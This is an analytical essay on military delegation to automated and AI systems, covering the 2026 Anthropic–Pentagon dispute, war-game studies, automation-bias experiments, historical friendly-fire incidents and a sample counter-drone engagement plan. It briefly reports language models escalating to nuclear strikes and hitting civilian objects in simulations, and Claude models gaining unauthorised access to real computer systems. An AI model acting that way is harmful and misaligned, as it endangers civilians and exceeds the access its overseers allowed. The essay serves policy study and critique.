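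A commander who delegates the defence of twenty bases to twenty captains also spreads the risk of error more than one who delegates it to twenty copies of a program, because the copies share any flaw. Suppose each captain's crew has a 1% chance of failing to recognise a new type of friendly helicopter. On average, 0.2 crews will fail, and if their mistakes are independent, it is almost impossible for all twenty to fail together. If the bases instead use the same software, and it has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it misidentify the helicopter, the average is still 0.2 failures, but there is a 1% chance that every base will shoot at the helicopter.

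Machines do not tire, panic or want revenge, and engineers can test them thousands of times before anyone depends on them. These advantages matter most for narrow, repetitive tasks. Mission command is most useful when an order no longer fits the situation, which is also when a captain's advantages over a machine matter most.

### Machines are or will be reliable enough

To judge whether a machine is reliable enough, testers need a defined task and an acceptable error rate. For some tasks, testing can then give an answer. If a gun correctly holds fire in 300 independent trials with friendly aircraft, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%, because a gun with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. A test range can run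 that many, but the results apply only to the kinds of aircraft, weather and jamming tested.

General-purpose AI models are harder to test because they can do so many things. Their reliability became the subject of a political dispute in February 2026, when the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

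On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine are vital to defending democracy, and that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" too. But he thought that the leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, that these weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

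The department objected to a supplier setting the limits; it did not reply that the models were reliable. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, argued that the government should have the final say over how it uses the technology, according to a person familiar with the talks who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sean Parnell, its spokesman, said the department had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). The department wanted permission for "all lawful purposes". Parnell wrote that if Anthropic did not agree by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February, the department would end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk (ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*).

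Amodei refused. He pointed out that the label treated Claude as a danger, yet officials had also threatened to force the change under the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security. The letter confirming the label arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company would challenge the label in court, and that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

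The two sides were closer on weapons than their dispute suggests, but their terms differ in meaning. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both target selection and attack. If a commander switches on such a weapon in the morning and it attacks by itself in the afternoon, Parnell could say that a human was involved, but Anthropic's limit might still forbid supplying the model for it.

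The department is right that an elected government should set military policy. Bondar and Mande share this concern and conclude that the military should own the software that directs its drones, so that a chief executive's decision cannot disrupt it. But a government's right to decide does not show that a system works. Amodei's statement contains no test results either, and it concerned the general-purpose models of early 2026, not the far simpler software that lets a ship's gun track a missile. More capable models may also fail in new ways. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

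Asked in March about the American demand for unrestricted military use of AI, China's defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that giving algorithms power over life and death risked "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). China has an interest in criticising its rival, but its own specialists share this worry.

### Language models in war games

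War games can test how language models would handle decisions much larger than whether to fire a single shot. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, each playing eight fictional countries at once over 14 turns. The games started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training produced the worst results. Rong and Hu appear to mean this study when they write that models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture.

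Newer models have not removed the concern. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to give way to its opponent, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested the choice of targets more directly. In 90 simulated crises set in three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose to attack some civilian objects. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so the number of strikes depends heavily on which model a military buys. The models also accepted more civilian harm in later turns.

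People escalate in war games too, so these numbers mean little without a human comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional US-China crisis to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to teams simulated by language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed more with details of the scenario.

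These studies all used text games, in which the designers chose the available actions and a model may treat a nuclear strike as a move in a story. They also tested ordinary commercial models, without the special training or fixed limits that a military might add, so their results cannot be used to predict how a purpose-built system would act in a real crisis. They show that a model that follows instructions well and writes fluently about strategy may still lack restraint. Nobody has published results for a military system that would resolve this concern.

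### How far the counter-drone case carries

Letting a gun fire automatically at drones over a base is easier to justify than most delegation to machines, for four reasons. The base is already under attack, so waiting is dangerous. The targets have no people aboard. The gun covers a small area that a commander can clear of friendly aircraft. The crew learns within seconds whether a shot worked, so it can stop the gun after a mistake. The table shows how many of these features remain when software takes over larger decisions.

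| Decision | Defence against an attack under way? | Objects only? | Small area? | Time until the result is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at drones over a base | Yes | Yes, in cleared airspace | Yes | Seconds |
| Allocating air defences across a country | Partly | The targets are, but people go unprotected | No | Days or weeks |
| Choosing targets for an attack | Usually not | Often not | No | Hours, weeks or never |
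| Deciding to escalate | Sometimes | No | No | After the enemy responds |

Allocating forces is the closest to the original case, and some of it is already routine. Software that assigns five incoming drones to five guns at one base has a clear goal. The goal is less clear when 60 interceptors must be shared among three cities. A program set only to minimise total damage might send all of them to the largest city and leave a small town with none. Whether that is the right choice depends on how much the commander values the town, its factory and its people's morale, but the program would make the allocation without anyone considering those questions. The town's losses may also appear only after weeks of raids, and it would be hard to tell whether a bad allocation or bad luck caused them.

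Choosing targets for an attack lacks most of the remaining features. A headquarters can usually postpone a strike for an hour while someone checks the target, which may have people inside. Feedback is slow and sometimes misleading. NOTUS reports that the girls' school American forces hit in Iran was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Faster decisions would not have corrected that label, and a drone's camera might have shown only a building where the database said there should be one.

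A decision to escalate is very different from a decision to fire at a drone, because its result depends on how another government reacts, and the first sign of that reaction may be a missile. Engineers can fly a friendly helicopter past a gun 300 times, but there have not been 300 comparable nuclear crises from which to learn a model's error rate. Simulations can provide that many crises, but only by assuming how leaders would respond, which is the main unknown. China-US Focus warns that AI-driven operations could outrun human commanders or "seduce" them, and turn an isolated incident into a military confrontation. A slow decision can be an advantage in a crisis because it gives the other side time to explain or retreat.

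The counter-drone case therefore supports delegating other decisions that share its features, such as intercepting missiles or torpedoes aimed at a ship, but it gives little support to delegating decisions that resemble it only in being military and urgent.

### Who answers for a machine's decision

The Defense Department holds the operator and the chain of command responsible for using AI lawfully. An official told NOTUS that this responsibility does not lie "within the software itself". According to CSIS, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 also places accountability at every level of command.

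Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the weapon's choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

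The usual reply is that whoever authorised the system is responsible for what it does. *Meaningful Human Command* makes this argument by tracing every autonomous attack back to human decisions. Similarly, an owner who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park cannot escape blame by saying that the dog chose whom to bite. A weapon's unpredictability can even increase the commander's responsibility, since turning it on without knowing what it will do may itself be reckless.

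The reply works well in some cases and poorly in others. Suppose an automatic gun shoots down an evacuation helicopter. If the commander knew that helicopters used the route and turned the gun on anyway, the commander is to blame. If an update the day before had stopped the gun from recognising helicopters, and nobody had told the base, most of the blame belongs to the people who released the update without testing it. If everyone tested and planned carefully and the gun still made a very rare mistake, perhaps nobody is to blame, as can also happen with a careful human crew. The government still owes the families an explanation and compensation.

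Machines do make it harder to find out which of these cases has occurred. Investigators can ask a crew what they saw and why they fired, but for software they need records of its data, version and settings. The people responsible may work for several companies and offices, and each may have made a small, reasonable choice without knowing about the others.

Criminal law is also hard to apply. A commander who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish them. But software cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. A commander who was only careless might face dismissal or discipline, which is a real penalty but may seem slight to the families of the dead.

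American and Chinese officials draw opposite lessons from the fact that a machine cannot bear responsibility. People's Liberation Army Daily gives it as the main reason commanders must make the final decision. Under the American department's statement, a person remains responsible whatever the software does, which leaves room for the software to do more. The American position is right that responsibility need not disappear, but naming a responsible person is fair only if that person could learn how the system behaves, limit what it does and refuse to use it. A base commander with a well-tested gun can meet these conditions, but an official who authorised software to choose its own response to a crisis would be accepting responsibility for actions they could not know in advance.

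### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. This planned American headquarters will be for drone and robot forces, though its name can suggest that the United States has already decided to let machines command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants it to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces and bring the people who buy them closer to those who use them. He also announced new career paths for soldiers who specialise in these systems.

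A human four-star officer will lead the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the headquarters should begin operating by 1 October. A temporary team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, is preparing the command. Each armed service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Congress must pass legislation to create a full command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if the law is late.

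The approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win the "cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. The mission statement contains nothing about letting software choose targets or direct troops, and Directive 3000.09 will still apply to the command's weapons. But the command could make delegating to software more tempting. If it buys drones faster than the services can train people to fly them, commanders will have to leave some drones on the ground or have each person supervise more of them.

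## Whether speed weakens human judgment

Critics of military AI expect judgment to suffer when one person has to supervise more drones and has less time for each. Katrina Manson similarly said that people were becoming less able to verify Maven's output. But while a fast attack, such as one by a jet drone, leaves an operator less time, fast software can save time, for example by merging three sensor displays into one. Speed could also do harm in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

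### Five ways speed could do harm

| Mechanism | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to check | The operator decides before looking at all the evidence | Errors rise as time shrinks, with or without AI, and fall when people get the time back |
| Automation bias | The operator relies on the software more than its accuracy warrants | People repeat the software's errors, even when they have time to check |
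| Loss of skill | People stop practising a task that software does for them | Errors grow over months and appear when the software fails |
| Pressure to keep up a rate | Commanders reward the number of decisions | Checks get shorter even when the enemy is not forcing the pace |
| Blame for inaction | People expect worse consequences for holding fire than for firing wrongly | Errors lean towards firing, especially after an attack that nobody stopped |

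Speed directly causes only the shortage of time. Automation bias can occur at any pace, although a hurried operator may rely on the software more because agreeing takes less effort than checking. This bias can lead to an error of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at a helicopter that the software has mislabelled as hostile. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the software gave no alert, perhaps because it had filtered out a slow quadcopter.

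People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's output although it is more reliable than the alternative. This can be just as deadly at a base under attack, since a crew that ignores a correct "hostile" label may let the drone through. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with a computer's help, cites a review that found that under-reliance on AI is more common than over-reliance.

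Better software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can still reduce total errors, even if operators catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If a program is wrong 10% of the time and its operators catch 70% of the mistakes, 3% of decisions are still wrong. If a better program is wrong 1% of the time and its operators catch only 10% of the mistakes, 0.9% of decisions are wrong.

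The expectation of blame can also push people to act or to hold back. Psychological research cited in the same paper finds that people usually condemn harmful actions more than harmful inaction. The crew of a ship or base may expect more blame for inaction, because a missile they fail to stop can kill their own colleagues.

### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested responses to AI advice among 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Michael Horowitz also oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

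After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

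Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they could. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more are better at judging when to rely on it.

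The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small and the top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser.

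### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

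To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

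The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's tables give higher overall rates than its text, but in both the cadets changed their answers much less often than the public.) The researchers take the cadets' response to testing as evidence that they were better calibrated, meaning that their trust was closer to what the adviser deserved. However, the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a description of the adviser rather than to any difference in accuracy they had observed.

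The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret and may be a poor measure of distrust of AI. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would mean that West Point's training had not reduced aversion. But the cadet figure is based on 516 rounds, about as many as one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice. If the advice was right in half of them, cadets had about 258 chances to reject good advice, and the paper counts 229 rejections. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of these 229 rounds they had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to change it.

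The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, although it rests on only 20 mistakes. This difference does not prove that military education was the cause, because the cadets were also more often men, more often studied science or engineering, and took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots were familiar. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences, so the experiment offers little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

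Students answering a survey also face no danger, fatigue or shouting, and nobody dies if they are wrong. The experiment tested only errors of commission, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had missed.

It also did not test speed separately. The easier rounds allowed 10 seconds and the harder rounds 7, and the harder pictures also hid one of the identifying features completely. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but either the shorter time or the worse picture could explain that. The main comparison between cadets and the public used only the easier rounds.

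### Experiments that changed the pace

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied time pressure more directly in a medical experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct assessment.

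Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors grew larger when the AI was wrong. More experienced experts relied on it less. A decision to fire is yes or no, but the operator first has to estimate how likely a track is to be hostile. If wrong advice shifts that estimate further under time pressure, it may cross the threshold at which the operator fires. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure, while others found less.

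The timing of an AI's advice may also affect human judgment. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 volunteers watched the view from a simulated drone and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. A coloured marker showed an AI's assessment, either immediately or after a delay. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 87.1% with immediate advice and 90.3% with delayed advice. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with immediate advice and 61.1% with delayed advice.

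The researchers suggest that the delay let people form their own view first. But the fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of timing and accuracy. The researchers also simulated teams by combining the volunteers' answers. When the AI's advice was wrong, teams of eight were 100% accurate with the slow AI but only 74% accurate with the fast one, because the fast AI tended to mislead people in the same way. If that holds for real crews, adding operators may not protect a base when they all see the same wrong label.

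More time does not always improve decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at rejecting wrong AI advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice. Participants with more at stake took longer and still tended to accept more wrong advice, though this result was not conclusive. A person who decides slowly may simply trust their own first answer more, or worry more about contradicting the AI.

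The US Air Force's DASH experiments involved serving personnel, but they mainly tested how quickly software can produce plans. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in the second experiment AI generated ten options for attacking a target in about eight seconds, while human teams took 16 minutes to generate three. Some of the AI's options would not have worked, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. If an officer needs 90 seconds to check each option, checking all ten takes 15 minutes, which is nearly all the time saved.

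The software did better in the third experiment, which involved American, Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best programs produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of these were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. The figures come from the Air Force and compare the best software with typical human performance, but they are evidence against the assumption that a slower, human process is more careful.

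Operators came to trust the software more during the third experiment. One lieutenant said some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a starting point. Neither account reports whether anyone tested the operators with deliberately flawed plans, so it is unclear whether their trust rose faster than their ability to catch mistakes.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter over the Persian Gulf and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructed the decision almost second by second from the ship's data tapes.

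The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that fighters also used. One operator reported a military identification code associated with Iranian F-14s, which the airliner was not transmitting. He had left his equipment set to the airfield's range, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor then repeatedly warned that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although his display would have shown it climbing.

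The captain's air-warfare officer passed on the warning without checking the altitude on his own display. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Medical experts assisting the investigators suggested that the sailor's mind had fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes the investigators' view that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

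The ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data, but the crew misread the aircraft's altitude. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats the case as algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry does not support that description, because Aegis had not told the crew that the aircraft was an airliner. In his review of the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft.

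Speed clearly mattered, because the crew had only seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire, and the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide. Yet he had held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because he lacked other evidence of an attack, and the officer beside him needed only a glance to check the altitude. Lack of time made the mistake harder to correct, but it does not explain why the crew read the airliner's climb as a descent. Their expectation of an attack explains that better.

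The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, given the other signs of an attack and how little time was left. If Crowe was right, a correct reading might not have saved the airliner.

The captain also had reason to fear acting too late. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first and had an unambiguous duty to protect their crews. The inquiry does not establish that fear of blame changed the captain's decision, but the revised rules made waiting harder to justify.

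The fault therefore lay with the people and the procedures, and partly with the design of the displays. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended exploring a way for them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That would have automated a small part of the work and might have given the captain a reason to question what he was hearing.

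### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 ten days later, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Units compounded the error by following an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

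In the Tornado case, the first mistake was a software error. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic challenge that should have identified it as friendly. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the crew operating the system had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms.

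Speed mattered differently here than in the Vincennes case. With more time, the machine's mistake would probably have been corrected without anyone having to notice it. But the crew could not know that, and waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile.

It is harder to say whether the crew showed automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that when procedures instruct people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers responsible for those procedures are at fault. A crew that follows its training and accepts a wrong label makes the same mistake as a careless crew, but telling it to pay more attention would not fix the problem. The Patriot crews needed better classification rules, training on false alarms and better information about friendly aircraft.

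### Targets that could have waited

The ship and missile crews believed they were under attack. Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza is different, because the people it identified were usually not about to attack those deciding whether to strike. Lavender is software that helps Israeli intelligence search for suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it.

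The Israeli military disputed this account. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation. The paper says the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before approving a target. The records that could settle the dispute are not public.

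Even if the 20-second reviews took place, the software did not make them necessary. At that pace, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A hundred analysts could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in about eight working days. Such short reviews would suggest pressure to keep up a rate of strikes, or commanders who did not think longer checks were worthwhile. If the military's account is right, the main question is still about procedure, namely whether commanders set the required level of confidence too low.

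The strike on a girls' school during the 2026 war with Iran seems to have stemmed from a reportedly outdated record that labelled the school a military facility. It is unclear whether AI had any part in selecting the target. A human analyst or a program could have read the record correctly and still made the same mistake.

Nobody has shown that speed caused the strike, though it may have removed a chance to prevent it. Because the target was a building, planners could have checked a recent image days or weeks beforehand. Investigators would need to establish when someone last verified the record, whether newer images were available, and how long the reviewers spent on the target. The failure began long before the war if nobody had looked at the record for years, but the pace of the campaign would explain much of it if a reviewer had a recent image and no time to open it.

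### Whether trained intuition can keep up

Some philosophers think that critics of fast decisions underestimate what experienced people can do. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people can learn to judge a large machine-learning system even though nobody can fully trace how it turns its inputs into an output. A dog handler learns from small cues what a dog is about to do without needing to understand its brain. An operator who has worked with a program for months might similarly sense that it is struggling in fog or near an airport.

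They also treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can use up. In their view, a commander should not use an opaque system unless doing without it would exhaust the judgment needed for other decisions and no better alternative is available. In their example, a commander facing attacks on several fronts might let a system handle only incoming missiles and drones, which would protect her judgment from the speed of those attacks and let her think about everything else.

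This is a good argument for automating the most repetitive part of a base's defence. There is also some evidence that experience helps. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the American crews in Iraq and Syria could often tell drones from birds by their tracks. But Wood and Rebera report no experiment, and trained intuition can fail, as it did aboard the Vincennes. The crew's experience and intelligence briefings had prepared them to see an attack, and the air-warfare officer trusted colleagues he knew well.

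The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it becomes reliable only when a situation contains regular cues and people get enough practice with clear feedback. A counter-drone operator learns quickly whether a drone fell, but may never learn whether it was hostile. If software makes 2,000 recommendations a year and 99.5% of them are right, the operator sees only ten mistakes, perhaps all of different kinds. An update can also change the software's behaviour overnight, so the operator's experience with the earlier version may no longer apply.

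Treating judgment as a limited resource also has a practical problem. Wood and Rebera suggest that a commander who delegated tasks should end the mission or day with almost no capacity for judgment left, because otherwise she did not need to delegate. That would leave her little for a second raid, and a tired commander may also be bad at noticing how tired she is.

They hope that using opaque systems only when necessary will keep people's skills from fading, but admit they have no sure remedy if commanders always delegate the same task first. For counter-drone crews, that task would probably be identification or tracking. An armed force could measure the loss of skill by switching off the software in exercises every few months and recording how quickly and accurately crews work without it.

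Testing the argument about intuition would require operators with months of experience on one system and newcomers with the same general training. Both groups would judge the same recorded tracks, sometimes in 6 seconds and sometimes in 30, so that only the time limit varied. Some of the system's recommendations would be wrong, and the test would count both wrong recommendations accepted and correct ones rejected. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. An operator who rejects 8 of those and 9 of the 90 correct ones is showing good judgment. One who rejects 8 wrong ones and 45 correct ones is merely suspicious, and would let many attackers through.

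Halfway through, engineers would update the software so that it made different mistakes. The organisers would also compare the operators with a simple rule, such as checking the camera for every track near a friendly flight path. If experienced operators did better than both the newcomers and the rule even with 6 seconds, that would be strong evidence for trained intuition. If they did better only with 30 seconds, speed would be weakening the skill that is supposed to compensate for it. If their advantage disappeared after the update, crews would need to practise with every new version before anyone relied on their intuition in an attack.

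## Limits that commanders can set before an attack

Even a well-trained operator cannot judge twenty drones individually in half a minute. But a commander can make many of those judgments beforehand by setting where, when and against what a machine may act alone, and leaving all other decisions to people. This is a middle position between approving every shot and letting software choose freely. Bill Edwards, who directs counter-drone training at ENSCO, argues for a version of it in *Disciplined Autonomy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which describes mature AI systems as "bounded executors of human intent". He wants systems to earn authority in stages, beginning with showing people what the sensors detect. He does not specify how well a system must perform to reach the next stage, although a base commander needs numerical limits.

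### What a commander can fix in advance

The most basic tool is weapons control status, which runs from "free" through "tight" to "hold", the most restrictive. According to the US Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a status can apply to one kind of weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft, so a commander might set jammers to free and guns to tight. "Weapons free" covers only drones. A soldier can usually see that a small aeroplane isn't a drone, but software needs a test to tell them apart before it can apply the status.

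Commanders can also restrict the airspace around a base. A base defence zone extends no farther than the base's short-range weapons can reach, and aircraft must follow fixed procedures for entry, exit and identification. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper, compares it to the restricted airspace that the FAA can create over bases in the United States. The FAA has kept aircraft away from two Navy submarine bases, in Washington state and Georgia, since 2005 and 2006, partly to make hostile aircraft easier to identify. Any aircraft in a zone closed to friendly traffic is more suspicious, though its pilot may simply be lost.

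Within a zone, the commander can limit the machine to certain types of target. These are better defined by speed, height and direction, which radar can measure, than by a label such as "hostile", which software has to infer.

The commander can also require jamming before shooting, in line with the Task Force 401 handbook, which treats shooting as a last resort. However, in three seconds of jamming, a Geran-2 comes 150 metres closer and a Geran-5 jet drone 500 metres closer. Jamming will not turn either drone away if it is following a preset route that does not depend on radio or satellite signals.

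Limits on firing time and the number of targets restrict the damage from mistakes that nobody has noticed. If automatic fire ends after 30 minutes or six targets, a program that mistakes friendly drones for enemy ones can attack at most six before someone has to review its actions.

A stop control works only if the crew understands what happens when they release it. An April 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a case where this understanding failed. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate extra step. An officer later ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the system fired automatically and hit a second friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. A safer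 design would discard its targets whenever someone stops it and wait for a new order to fire.

Records can help prevent a mistake from being repeated. They should include the software version, the settings in force, what the operator's screen showed, and who changed or stopped anything. They should also include the shots the machine withheld, because a commander who sees only the shots it fired cannot tell whether the limits are too strict.

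### A plan for a base beside an airport

The following plan is for an invented American base in an allied country at risk of drone attacks. A civil airport lies 6 km to the east, and there is farmland to the west. The base has a radar that detects drones 10 km away, a jammer, twenty interceptor drones and a gun with a range of 1 km.

| Area | The machine may do alone | A person must approve | Forbidden |
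|---|---|---|---|
| Inner zone: up to 1 km west of the fence and 150 m high | Jam any unscheduled drone; fire the gun, if automatic mode is on and the target passes every check | All other gunfire | Gunfire while a friendly aircraft or interceptor is in the zone |
| Outer zone: from 1 to 10 km west | Track drones and recommend interceptors | Jamming; interceptors, against one drone or a group on the screen | Automatic attack |
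| Airport side: everything to the east | Track drones and alert the control tower | Jamming of drone control signals, if the tower agrees; interceptors, if the base commander orders them after the tower has cleared the airspace | Gunfire; jamming of satellite navigation |

In automatic mode, the gun may fire only at an object that is heading for the base at more than 30 metres per second, measures less than 4 metres across on camera, and is still approaching after three seconds of jamming. The operator decides whether to fire at slower objects, because they take at least 33 seconds to cross the inner zone. If any check fails or the camera's view is obscured, the gun holds fire and the decision passes to the operator.

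Only the base commander may turn on automatic mode. It lasts for 30 minutes or six targets, and either the commander or the officer on watch can then renew it. The officer on watch may stop any weapon or tighten any rule at once, but may not loosen one. Higher headquarters and the host government must agree before anyone moves a zone or changes the gun's checks, and no software may change the plan.

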